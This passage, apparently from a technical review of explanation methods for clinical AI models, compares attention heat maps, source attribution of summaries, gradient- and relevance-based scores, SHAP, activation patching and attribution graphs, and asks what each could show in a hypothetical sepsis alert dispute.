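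The team also measured how much each prediction varied when they slightly altered the input, since an unsteady prediction is more likely to be wrong. They trained a second model to estimate from this variation how likely each prediction was to be correct, once with the physicians' agreement scores and once without. The scores had no significant effect on the estimated uncertainty, though they should have reduced it if a sensible map were a sign of a reliable prediction. One study of one cancer can't rule out a smaller benefit, but it provides no evidence that doctors should trust a prediction more because its map looks right. The researchers warn that superficial explanations could lead physicians to rely on uncertain predictions.

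The review for anaesthetists warns against reading weights as importance, but it credits attention with "genuine interpretability" for signals recorded over time. Its main example is a model of anaesthetic depth that gave more weight to slow brain waves when anaesthesia was deeper, as physiology would predict. Such agreement with what experts expect is a useful check on a model's general behaviour, and the opposite pattern would have been alarming, but it does not establish that slow waves produced a particular patient's reading.

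*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) studies vision-language models that give written answers to questions about chest X-rays. It tests the heat maps' agreement with radiologists' annotations separately from their causal effect, which makes it more informative than a comparison with boxes alone. The first test compares each heat map with the radiologist's box and with control boxes that are shifted, far away or of a different size, so that a map doesn't score well just because the box is large. The second uses the radiologists' detailed outlines. The third hides the image's patches one at a time, running the model 256 times per case, to find out whether the highlighted patches affect the answer.

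Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests, while the comparison models, built only to classify chest X-rays, passed them all. Heat maps can therefore both match a radiologist's marks and reflect what the model used. But a hospital can't assume that a new product's heat maps do both just because those of an older type of model did.

### Combining attention with gradients

The best results for attention on patient records come from a method that combines the weights with other information. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods on hospital data. The models were a recurrent network, the same network with an attention layer, and a Transformer. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Fan and colleagues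 scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which is high only when an explanation does well on both deletion measures.

The Chefer method could be used on the two models with attention, giving six combinations of model and task. It beat random scores in all six and integrated gradients, the strongest alternative, in four. It was also about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues conclude that attention, "when leveraged properly", is an efficient basis for faithful explanations. The result suggests that attention weights hold useful information, which becomes much clearer when gradients are used to measure how the output responds to them. It does not support the use of ordinary heat maps, because the study did not test raw attention weights.

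The Transformer predicted length of stay correctly in only 24% of cases, compared with 59% for the recurrent network, and Fan and colleagues think this explains the Chefer method's one poor result. When attention was added to the recurrent network, its F1 score for ketoacidosis, which few patients had, fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Fan and colleagues argue that adding attention did not harm the network's predictions, but this is true only for death and length of stay. Even a faithful explanation is of little use to a hospital if the model rarely identifies the patients it is meant to find.

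### Tracing a clinical summary to its source

The case for using attention is stronger when the task is to find the source of a statement. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents CLINTRACE, which links each sentence of an AI-written clinical summary to the sentences it draws on in the original document. CLINTRACE needs no extra training because it reuses the attention weights the model computes while writing the summary.

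For each summary token, CLINTRACE averages the attention weights on the source document over all layers and heads. It sums these averages within each source sentence and assigns the token to the sentence with the largest total. A summary sentence then cites every source sentence to which a large enough share of its tokens was assigned. If seven out of ten tokens are assigned to the third source sentence and three to the eighth, a threshold of 25% would cite both, while one of 50% would cite only the third. An attached image counts as one more possible source.

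CLINTRACE also uses the same totals to compute a groundedness score for each summary sentence. For each token in the sentence, it records how much attention the token's chosen source sentence received, then combines these values, for example by averaging them. A low score means that the attention was spread thinly, which Yan and colleagues treat as a warning that the model may have invented the statement. In one of their examples, the lowest-scoring sentence reported that the doctor had stressed the need for further investigation, which the doctor had never said.

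Yan and colleagues tested CLINTRACE on 1,662 online consultations and 1,603 radiology reports, using two models of similar size, the general model Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has additional medical training. On text, CLINTRACE's citations had F1 scores between 88 and 97 out of 100. When the researchers asked the models to cite their own sources, the scores were between 29 and 42, and random citations scored about 30. Because the models' own citations were so close to chance, they were easy to beat, and CLINTRACE's high scores are more impressive than its margin over them. On consultations, CLINTRACE found exactly the right set of sources for only about 60% of sentences.

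Groundedness detected unsupported statements less successfully, with an AUC of 0.77 for the medical model and 0.59 for the general one. A simpler check, which compares the meaning of each summary sentence with the closest sentence in the source, reached 0.76 and 0.70. Attention had no real advantage on the medical model and did worse on the general one, though it required almost no extra computation.

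Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training gives attention a more meaningful structure. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models they compared were also built on different base models.

They propose withholding the least grounded sentences until a clinician has reviewed them. For the medical model, withholding 20% of sentences raised the share of remaining sentences fully supported by the source from 61.7% to 72.6%. Of the 3,000 sentences, 1,150 were faulty, so these percentages imply that the 600 withheld sentences included about 490 of the faulty ones. A clinician who checked only the withheld sentences would miss the other 660 or so, more than half of the total. For the general model, the improvement was at most about three percentage points.

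The researchers took the reference answers for both the citations and the errors from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and checked 100 of them by hand. They note that a model used this way may be biased where clinical reasoning is subtle or a sentence contains a negation. They also describe their attributions as "correlational, not causal" and present the results as evidence that the method is feasible, not that it is ready for use.

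A summary can misreport its source even when the right source has been found. When CLINTRACE cited exactly the right sentences for the medical model, the source fully supported only 63% of the statements. The model could attend to exactly the right words and still turn "no sign of fracture" into "sign of fracture". Clinicians can follow the link to the original sentence and correct the mistake. A sepsis score of 0.80 has no original sentence, so the same attention weights would not give a doctor anything to check it against.

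A citation also doesn't explain the choices behind a summary. If the summary mentions a patient's cough but leaves out the chest pain, CLINTRACE can link the cough to its source but has no summary sentence about the pain to score. To find out why the pain is missing, an investigator would have to change the input, for instance by deleting the cough or moving the chest pain to the start of the conversation, and have the model summarize it again.

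## Scoring the inputs by gradients, relevance and removal

Attribution methods are designed to give each input a score for how much it contributed to the output, which is what people often want from a heat map. Some use only the attention weights, some trace the calculation backwards through the whole network, and others rerun the model on altered inputs. The methods need different kinds of access to the model, and their scores mean different things.

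### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout estimates how much of each input token reaches the final vector after every layer has mixed the tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It needs only the attention weights from one run. For each layer, the software averages the weights over all heads to get a table A, then computes

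Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Here I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual stream, through which each token keeps its earlier content. The software then multiplies the Â tables of all layers together. Suppose the temperature's position takes 0.2 of its content from the culture order in the first layer, and the final position takes 0.3 from the temperature's position in the second. This route carries 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the order's content to the final position, and rollout adds up all such routes.

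Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a model trained on film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

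Rollout needs almost no computation beyond the original run, but it assumes that information mixes in proportion to the weights. It leaves out the value vectors and feed-forward blocks, and its scores have no sign. Its assumption that half of each updated vector comes from other tokens is also crude, since Kobayashi and colleagues put the share in BERT at about a fifth. In models where tokens can draw only on earlier ones, rollout is biased toward the start of the input, which in a patient record means the oldest events. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that "influence" in a rollout analysis refers to this simplified flow, not to what happens to the network's vectors.

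### Weighting attention by its effect

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's multiplication across layers but changed the tables. The user first picks an output, such as "sepsis". For every attention weight, the software then computes that output's gradient and a relevance, which is a share of the output traced back to the weight. Each layer's table becomes

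Â = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

The plus sign means that negative products become zero, so a normal lactate result that lowered the alert score cannot receive a negative value. The result ranks the tokens by how strongly they supported the chosen output, so unlike a rollout map, it can differ between two diagnoses for the same patient. The scores do not add up to the output. The method needs access to the model's internals, but it takes only a forward and a backward pass, so it is fast enough for a live display.

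### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its own inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit adds 3 from the culture order and −1 from the lactate result to get 2, and its relevance is 2, the order receives 3 and the lactate result −1. The total stays at 2, a property called conservation, and the scores keep their signs.

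This simple rule does not cover attention, where the network uses softmax and multiplies weights by values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) provides rules for these steps. When a weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the relevance. The value's half goes to the token that supplied the content, while the weight's half goes back through softmax to the query and key, so a token can also receive relevance for directing attention to another token. Softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP assigns the relevance of this default to a constant term, so the token scores need not add up exactly to the output.

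AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, but developers must write a rule for every type of layer. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than the alternatives, including removal methods, on several language models and vision Transformers.

The equal split makes the scores depend on how a multiplication is grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if it computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The two networks give the same output for every input, yet the largest score moves from the last number to the first. The paper confirms the effect in small networks without softmax. Softmax prevents this particular regrouping in ordinary attention, so the paper only suggests that the problem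 may occur there too. An auditor should still record the versions of the explanation software and the model code.

*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for Transformers ignore positional encoding, which breaks conservation. Delphi-2M uses age as position, so these versions could miss how much it mattered that a diagnosis came early in life.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

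A gradient taken at the patient's own values can miss an input that mattered. Suppose a model's risk estimate rises with lactate up to 4 mmol/L and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 8 mmol/L, a small change in lactate does not alter the estimate, so the gradient is zero, even though the high lactate raised the estimate.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

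IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The score for input i is its distance from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient along the line. For a token, the software computes a score for each number in its vector and adds them up. The scores satisfy completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. The software approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs a gradient, so the method takes far more computation than AttnLRP. An auditor can check whether there were enough steps by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs.

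A small example shows how much depends on the baseline. Let L be lactate in mmol/L and T the number of degrees by which the temperature exceeds 37 °C, and suppose a model computes

F = 0.10 + 0.05L + 0.05LT

A patient with a lactate of 2 and a temperature of 39 °C scores 0.40. The baseline temperature is 37 °C, but the baseline lactate can be either 1, a normal result, or 0, which this model's software enters when the result is missing.

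| Baseline lactate | Baseline output | Lactate's score | Temperature's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (1) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Missing (0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The gradient for lactate is 0.05 + 0.05T, which averages 0.10 along either line. Lactate moves by 1 from the normal baseline and by 2 from the missing one, so its score doubles. Temperature's score falls because its effect depends on lactate, which is lower on average along the second line. Temperature is therefore the main contributor in the first row and lactate in the second, although the patient and the model are the same.

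If the patient's lactate were a normal 1, its score would be 0 against the normal baseline and +0.10 against the missing one. A doctor who saw the second score might think the result was a sign of sepsis. Both scores are correct, but the first helps explain why the model's output is higher for this patient than for a healthy one, while the second shows how having a lactate result at all changes the output. If the display omits the baseline, the doctor has to guess which comparison was made.

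Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero. For clinical text models, the baseline is often the padding token, a filler that developers add to make inputs equally long. *Building a trustworthy AI differential diagnosis application for Crohn's disease* uses this baseline. It represents missing text, not a healthy patient. Points on the line between the padding vector and the vector for "fever" correspond to no real word, so part of the score comes from the model's response to inputs that were not in its training data.

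The mathematical basis of integrated gradients is attractive, but it does not settle which baseline to use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They give sets of conditions under which it is unique, but a vendor that cites a uniqueness theorem must still justify its baseline.

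Users can also lose completeness when they process the scores. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy* describes a model that reads radiology reports on kidney tumours. Its developers ran 50 steps and then summed the absolute values of the scores within each token. A word that counted against cancer could therefore rank as highly as one that counted for it, and the totals no longer matched the change in the output.

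### Removing inputs and sharing the credit

The simplest removal method takes out one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. The score has a clear meaning, and an auditor can compute it by running the model, without access to its parameters. But each input requires another run, so a record with 2,000 tokens takes 2,001 runs, including one on the full record.

This method fails when inputs overlap. Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the risk if either the vital signs or the nurse's observation score is abnormal, and both are. Removing either one doesn't change the risk, so both score zero. SHAP, which Shmatko and colleagues used to explain Delphi-2M, handles this by starting from a baseline and adding the inputs one by one in different orders. An input's score is the average change in the output when it is added. The vital signs add 0.20 in the half of the orders where they come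 first and nothing in the half where they come second, so they get 0.10. The nurse's score also gets 0.10. As with integrated gradients, exact SHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's.

Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so for long records the software samples the orders or takes another shortcut. Sampling makes the explanation partly random, so the decision record would need the explanation's random seed as well as the model's. SHAP also runs the model on mixtures of the patient's record and the baseline, such as a record with an antibiotic order but no admission. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar inputs could distort the scores.

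### How the methods perform on deletion tests

Chefer and colleagues compared their method with raw attention on 50,000 photographs. They masked the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the area under the curve of the network's accuracy, where a lower area is better. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) ran a similar test in *There is More to Attention*, using photographs of Mexican buildings. Their method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, combines the layers separately for each head, and keeps only values well above that head's average.

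| Method | Chefer and colleagues | Ayyar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.240 | not tested |
| Rollout | 0.201 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.414 |
| Chefer method | 0.170 | 0.325 |
| AttnLRP | not tested | 0.315 |
| Filtered attention with gradients | not tested | 0.282 |

The columns use different images and slightly different measures, so scores are comparable only within a column. Rollout beat raw attention, and methods that used gradients or relevance usually beat rollout, though Grad-CAM did worse in both studies. The gaps in the second column are small, and each method's scores had standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.19 across images, so the best method on average could easily be the wrong choice for a particular image.

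The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. When Ayyar and colleagues added the highest-scoring patches to an image instead of removing them, AttnLRP scored 0.55 and rollout 0.85, where higher is better. On film reviews, You and colleagues found a similar conflict. AttnLRP did better on deletion and insertion tests than CP-LRP, an older version that sends relevance only through the values, but CP-LRP agreed more closely with the effects of removing single words.

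Chefer et al., Achtibat et al. and Ayyar et al. each found their own method to be the best. Developers refine a method against the tests they plan to publish, so a hospital should run the deletion test on its own model and patient data.

### When the methods disagree

Neely and colleagues measured how far attribution methods agree by applying five of them to 500 texts from each of five datasets. The methods were integrated gradients, two SHAP variants, DeepLIFT and LIME. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly masked copies of the input. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau and left out pairs of methods that were similar by design.

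The average tau between these methods was 0.43 in a recurrent network and 0.11 in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. At 0.11, two methods put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order. The methods' average tau with rollout was 0.17. Even the two SHAP variants had an average tau of 0.28 across both networks, so a vendor that says it "uses SHAP" has not specified which explanation it provides.

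Low agreement between methods does not show that any of them is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that equals the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with baselines of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because small changes in the second never affect the output along the straight line from the baselines to the inputs. SHAP gives each input half the credit. Removing either input makes the output 0, so single removals give each a score of 1. All three calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and SHAP "somewhat subjective".

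Noise in the ranking of unimportant words can also lower tau, as Jain and Wallace conceded. Agreement between methods is weak evidence too, since methods with similar mathematics can make the same errors. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers test each method directly instead of grading methods by their agreement. Jain and Wallace's finding that attention disagrees with gradients is therefore weaker evidence against attention than their experiments that changed the weights.

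### Health records and a breast cancer model

In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) set out to explain CLMBR-T-Base, a model with 141 million parameters trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. The model was used to predict hospital stays of at least a week and transfers to intensive care. Huang and colleagues trained a second Transformer, with three layers, to imitate these predictions and applied SHAP to the imitation rather than to CLMBR-T-Base itself.

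The most common codes among the influential events were heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level. Huang and colleagues found that 31% of the influential events for long stays and 27% of those for intensive care matched lists of predictors from clinical research. They describe this as good alignment with clinical knowledge, but most of the events did not match, and they give no figure for events chosen at random. Hospitals record heart rate very often, so events chosen at random would also include many matches.

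The imitation was also a poor copy. For long stays, it found 60% of the positive cases, and 59% of the cases it marked as positive were false positives. For intensive care, it found a quarter of the positive cases, and the published figures suggest the test set had four. It could read at most 2,048 events, while the average record had about 2,400. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch as a limitation. SHAP scores for the imitation cannot explain an alert that the imitation would not have raised. The parameters of CLMBR-T-Base are public, so an auditor could test the original directly.

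*Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* describes a model closer to the sepsis example. Its developers applied integrated gradients directly to the model for 5,000 ward patients, then summed the scores for each medical concept across all of them. This gives a global explanation, which cannot explain an individual patient's alert.

Foppen used integrated gradients on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 20 breast cancer cases. The highest-scoring tokens matched the clinical factors experts would expect, and Foppen concludes that small models can provide the "algorithmic traceability" that regulators require. Running a model on a hospital's own computer makes it easier to replay a decision, because the hospital controls the version. But a match with expected factors shows only that an explanation is plausible, and 20 cases are too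 few to show how often it would fail. Foppen also describes the scores as statistical associations that fall short of causal clinical reasoning.

Attribution is also harder to define for generated text. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract* that each token a language model writes becomes an input for the next. Suppose a model writes that a tumour is HER2-positive, meaning that it makes too much of a growth protein, and then recommends trastuzumab, a drug for such tumours. The attribution for the drug's name may fall mostly on the model's own words "HER2-positive". If the model had misread the pathology report, the heat map would look medically sound and hide the error. An investigator would also have to trace "HER2-positive" back to the report.

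### What the scores could prove in the sepsis dispute

Suppose the investigator applies integrated gradients to the stored input from 02:14, using a reference patient who scores 0.10 as the baseline. The method attributes 0.48 to the orders for cultures and lactate, 0.07 to the three highlighted entries and 0.15 to everything else. These add up to 0.70, as required, because the alert score of 0.80 is 0.70 above the baseline score. In the deletion test, removing the orders lowered the alert score from 0.80 to 0.30. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the display left out the main contributors. The attribution alone would be weaker evidence, because another baseline could have given the orders a lower value.

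Only the rerun without the orders shows that the alert would have disappeared. The attribution would not show this, because its scores also divide up effects that several inputs produced together. The 0.32 left after subtracting 0.48 from 0.80 therefore does not predict the model's output without the orders.

The hospital's expert and the family's expert could also choose different methods or baselines and present conflicting rankings, even if both calculated them correctly. The hospital should therefore settle on the method, baseline and software version before it installs the model, and include them in the decision record. An expert who prefers another method should have to show that it does better on the same deletion tests.

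Attribution scores cannot show whether the model should have used the orders. Doctors order blood cultures for patients who look ill, so the orders may well improve the model's predictions on average, even though they make an alert less useful to a doctor who wants an independent opinion. The scores also cannot show whether the doctor would have given the fluid without the alert.

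## Tracing the steps inside the network

An attribution score connects an input to the output but does not describe the calculation between them. The orders for cultures and lactate could have raised the sepsis score because the network had learned that such orders mean a doctor suspects infection. Alternatively, it could have learned that patients who need any order at two in the morning tend to be very ill. The orders might have the same attribution score, 0.48, in either case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, try to tell such cases apart by finding the intermediate steps and altering them.

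### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The investigator needs two similar inputs with different outputs. One could be the stored record from 02:14, which scores 0.80, and the other a copy with routine orders in place of the cultures and lactate, which scores, say, 0.30. The investigator runs the model on the copy, but at one layer and one token position overwrites the vector with the one from the original run. The rest of the network then continues as usual. If the score rises to 0.70, that single vector has restored

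(0.70 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.8

of the difference. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information about the orders affects the score. For a record of 50 tokens and a network with 12 layers, like Delphi-2M, that takes 600 patched runs.

The investigator can also copy a state from the altered record's run into the original run to see whether the score falls. It may hardly fall, even if the original state was enough to restore the score in the altered run, because another part of the network can compensate. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had to alter between 3% and 10% of a language model's attention heads to change one answer. They suspect that later heads were compensating, since they could change the answer with fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed.

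Patching changes the calculation itself, so it gives better evidence of cause than a heat map does. But it only shows where important information is stored. The vector at the culture order's position might hold a suspicion of infection, the hour of the order, or both.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a vector rarely have one meaning each. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so they spread each concept over many units, and each unit responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. It computes

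a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Da + c

Here x is the original vector, a lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and W, D, b and c are learned. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance. The vector at the culture order might equal 2.1 times a "suspected infection" feature plus 0.8 times a "blood test" feature, plus a remainder that no feature captures.

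People name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, and they can get the name wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model adds two-digit numbers, a task where they could check each feature against every possible sum. They had concluded from ordinary text alone that one feature represented totals ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features for medical concepts can't be checked against a complete set of cases in this way.

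A feature can also be narrower than its name. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. A general feature can also fail to respond to cases that have their own specific features. For example, a feature for American cities may not respond to New York or Los Angeles. An auditor who switched off an "infection" feature and saw no change might therefore have missed a separate feature for infected catheters.

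### Tracing one diagnosis

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced part of a medical answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model the company released in 2024. Their prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When they asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned.

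To trace the answer, the researchers built a replacement model that keeps the original attention blocks but replaces the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from its input, so its features represent steps in the calculation. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

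The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which hold the difference between the two. These nodes represent computation that the features did not capture. They can influence later steps, but nothing in the graph leads into them, and nobody can interpret them.

The researchers also hold the attention weights and layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a pregnancy feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a preeclampsia feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. An attribution graph shows these effects as connections running from the input tokens through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least important parts. This typically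 cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. People then group features with related meanings by hand.

In the preeclampsia graph, features for the woman's condition and symptoms activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing diagnosis, were also active. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two likely answers.

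Lindsey and colleagues tested the proposed step by suppressing the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the answer, especially since the researchers fix the features' names and groupings before measuring the effects. It is weaker evidence for the whole graph, because the method pushes features below zero, a larger change than removing them, and the researchers usually report the layer where an intervention has the greatest effect.

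The case was also a textbook one. In another, a 45-year-old man had been tired and breathless for a month, his ankles swelled by evening, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promoted the answer but received little input from any of his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses, and another investigator could not tell from the same graph either.

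### How well the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer test model, the error was about 11.5%, and the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but the researchers define these nodes as whatever difference remains, so an exact match doesn't measure the quality of the graph.

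Interventions are a better check. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences predicted in the graphs. They also made the same changes in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of reasoning.

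Unusual text is also hard to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not tell what triggered the model's refusal. Hurried clinical notes full of local abbreviations might cause the same problem. The graphs leave out inactive features by default, so if a normal lactate result lowers a risk score by keeping an "infection" feature inactive, the graph may not show that effect.

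The method is also labour-intensive. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words, whereas a patient's record can contain thousands.

### Explaining the attention weights

Early attribution graphs took attention weights as given to make the effects between features simple to calculate. They could show that information had moved from one token to another, but not why a head had attended there, which was sometimes the main question. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not explain how the model chose it over A and C.

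Kamath and colleagues extended the method to explain attention scores. If each token's vector is a sum of features, a head's attention score before softmax is a sum of terms, one for each pair of query and key features, plus terms for the biases and reconstruction errors. They list the largest terms to see which pairs raised or lowered the score. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer to keep the calculation manageable. However, effects passing through feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for that particular input.

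In the history question, the important heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer. The trace did not extend to the previous step, in which the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid much of that computation. The method also has no automatic way to explain why a head did not attend to the other tokens, although softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others.

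Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify the small signals that parts of a network write into a token and that attention heads then read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the attention scores of two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, into contributions from readable features. With such methods, researchers can treat an attention weight as one step in a sequence that they test by intervention. It is still risky to assign a head a fixed function, because a head can behave quite differently on broad data than on one specific dataset, according to Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of this research.

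### Tracing in 2026

Outsiders can now build attribution graphs for some open models. The free software package *circuit-tracer* computes and displays the graph, including error nodes, and lets users change a feature to see the effect on the output. It needs a transcoder already trained for the model. The fidelity figures above come from general language models, so a hospital could not assume they apply to a sepsis Transformer that reads coded events. It would have to train a transcoder on its own model and measure the errors again.

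The two best-known industrial teams have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully decomposing models to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. One reason is a growing need for forensic investigations after models have misbehaved. A hospital's investigator does similar work, but often without access to the internals of a product the hospital has bought, while Anthropic's researchers have full access to their own models.

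In the sepsis dispute, a graph would be most useful as a source of hypotheses. Suppose the graph suggested that the model responded to any order placed at night. The investigator could replace the culture and lactate orders with an order for a sleeping tablet placed at the same time, then run the model again. If the score stayed near 0.80, this would support the hypothesis without relying on the feature names.

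### Models with a fixed route

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasons that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original. A short list of rules or a points score avoids this problem because the explanation is the calculation itself. Rudin also disputes that such models are generally less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful variables such as age and number of previous offences.

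The first part of Rudin's argument is strong, although an imperfect explanation can still be right about the one decision being investigated. Any loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model has to be measured for each task. Such models also don't suit every task. A hospital could plausibly use a points score to predict sepsis from twenty measurements, but no short list of rules can summarise a patient's notes. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more effort and expert knowledge to build.

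Some designs keep a neural network but restrict how it reaches its answer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, then bases its diagnosis only on those. *TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes which part of the network serves which diagnosis. Its model, also called TRACE, analyzes electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It uses a convolutional network, not a Transformer, to compress each recording into 32 numbers in three groups. Sixteen represent the heart's blood supply (perfusion), eight its structure and eight its electrical conduction. The model predicts heart attacks from the perfusion group alone and thickened heart muscle from the structure group alone. Only the "normal" prediction uses all 32 numbers. A penalty during training discourages the groups from duplicating each other.

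The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over diagnoses, on three collections of ECGs. ECGFounder is a much larger model trained on more than ten million recordings. The last column gives the best result from the unrestricted networks that Jia and colleagues trained themselves.

| Collection | TRACE | Concept bottleneck | ECGFounder | Best unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 72.6 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
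| Georgia | 67.4 | 57.9 | 64.6 | 61.0 |
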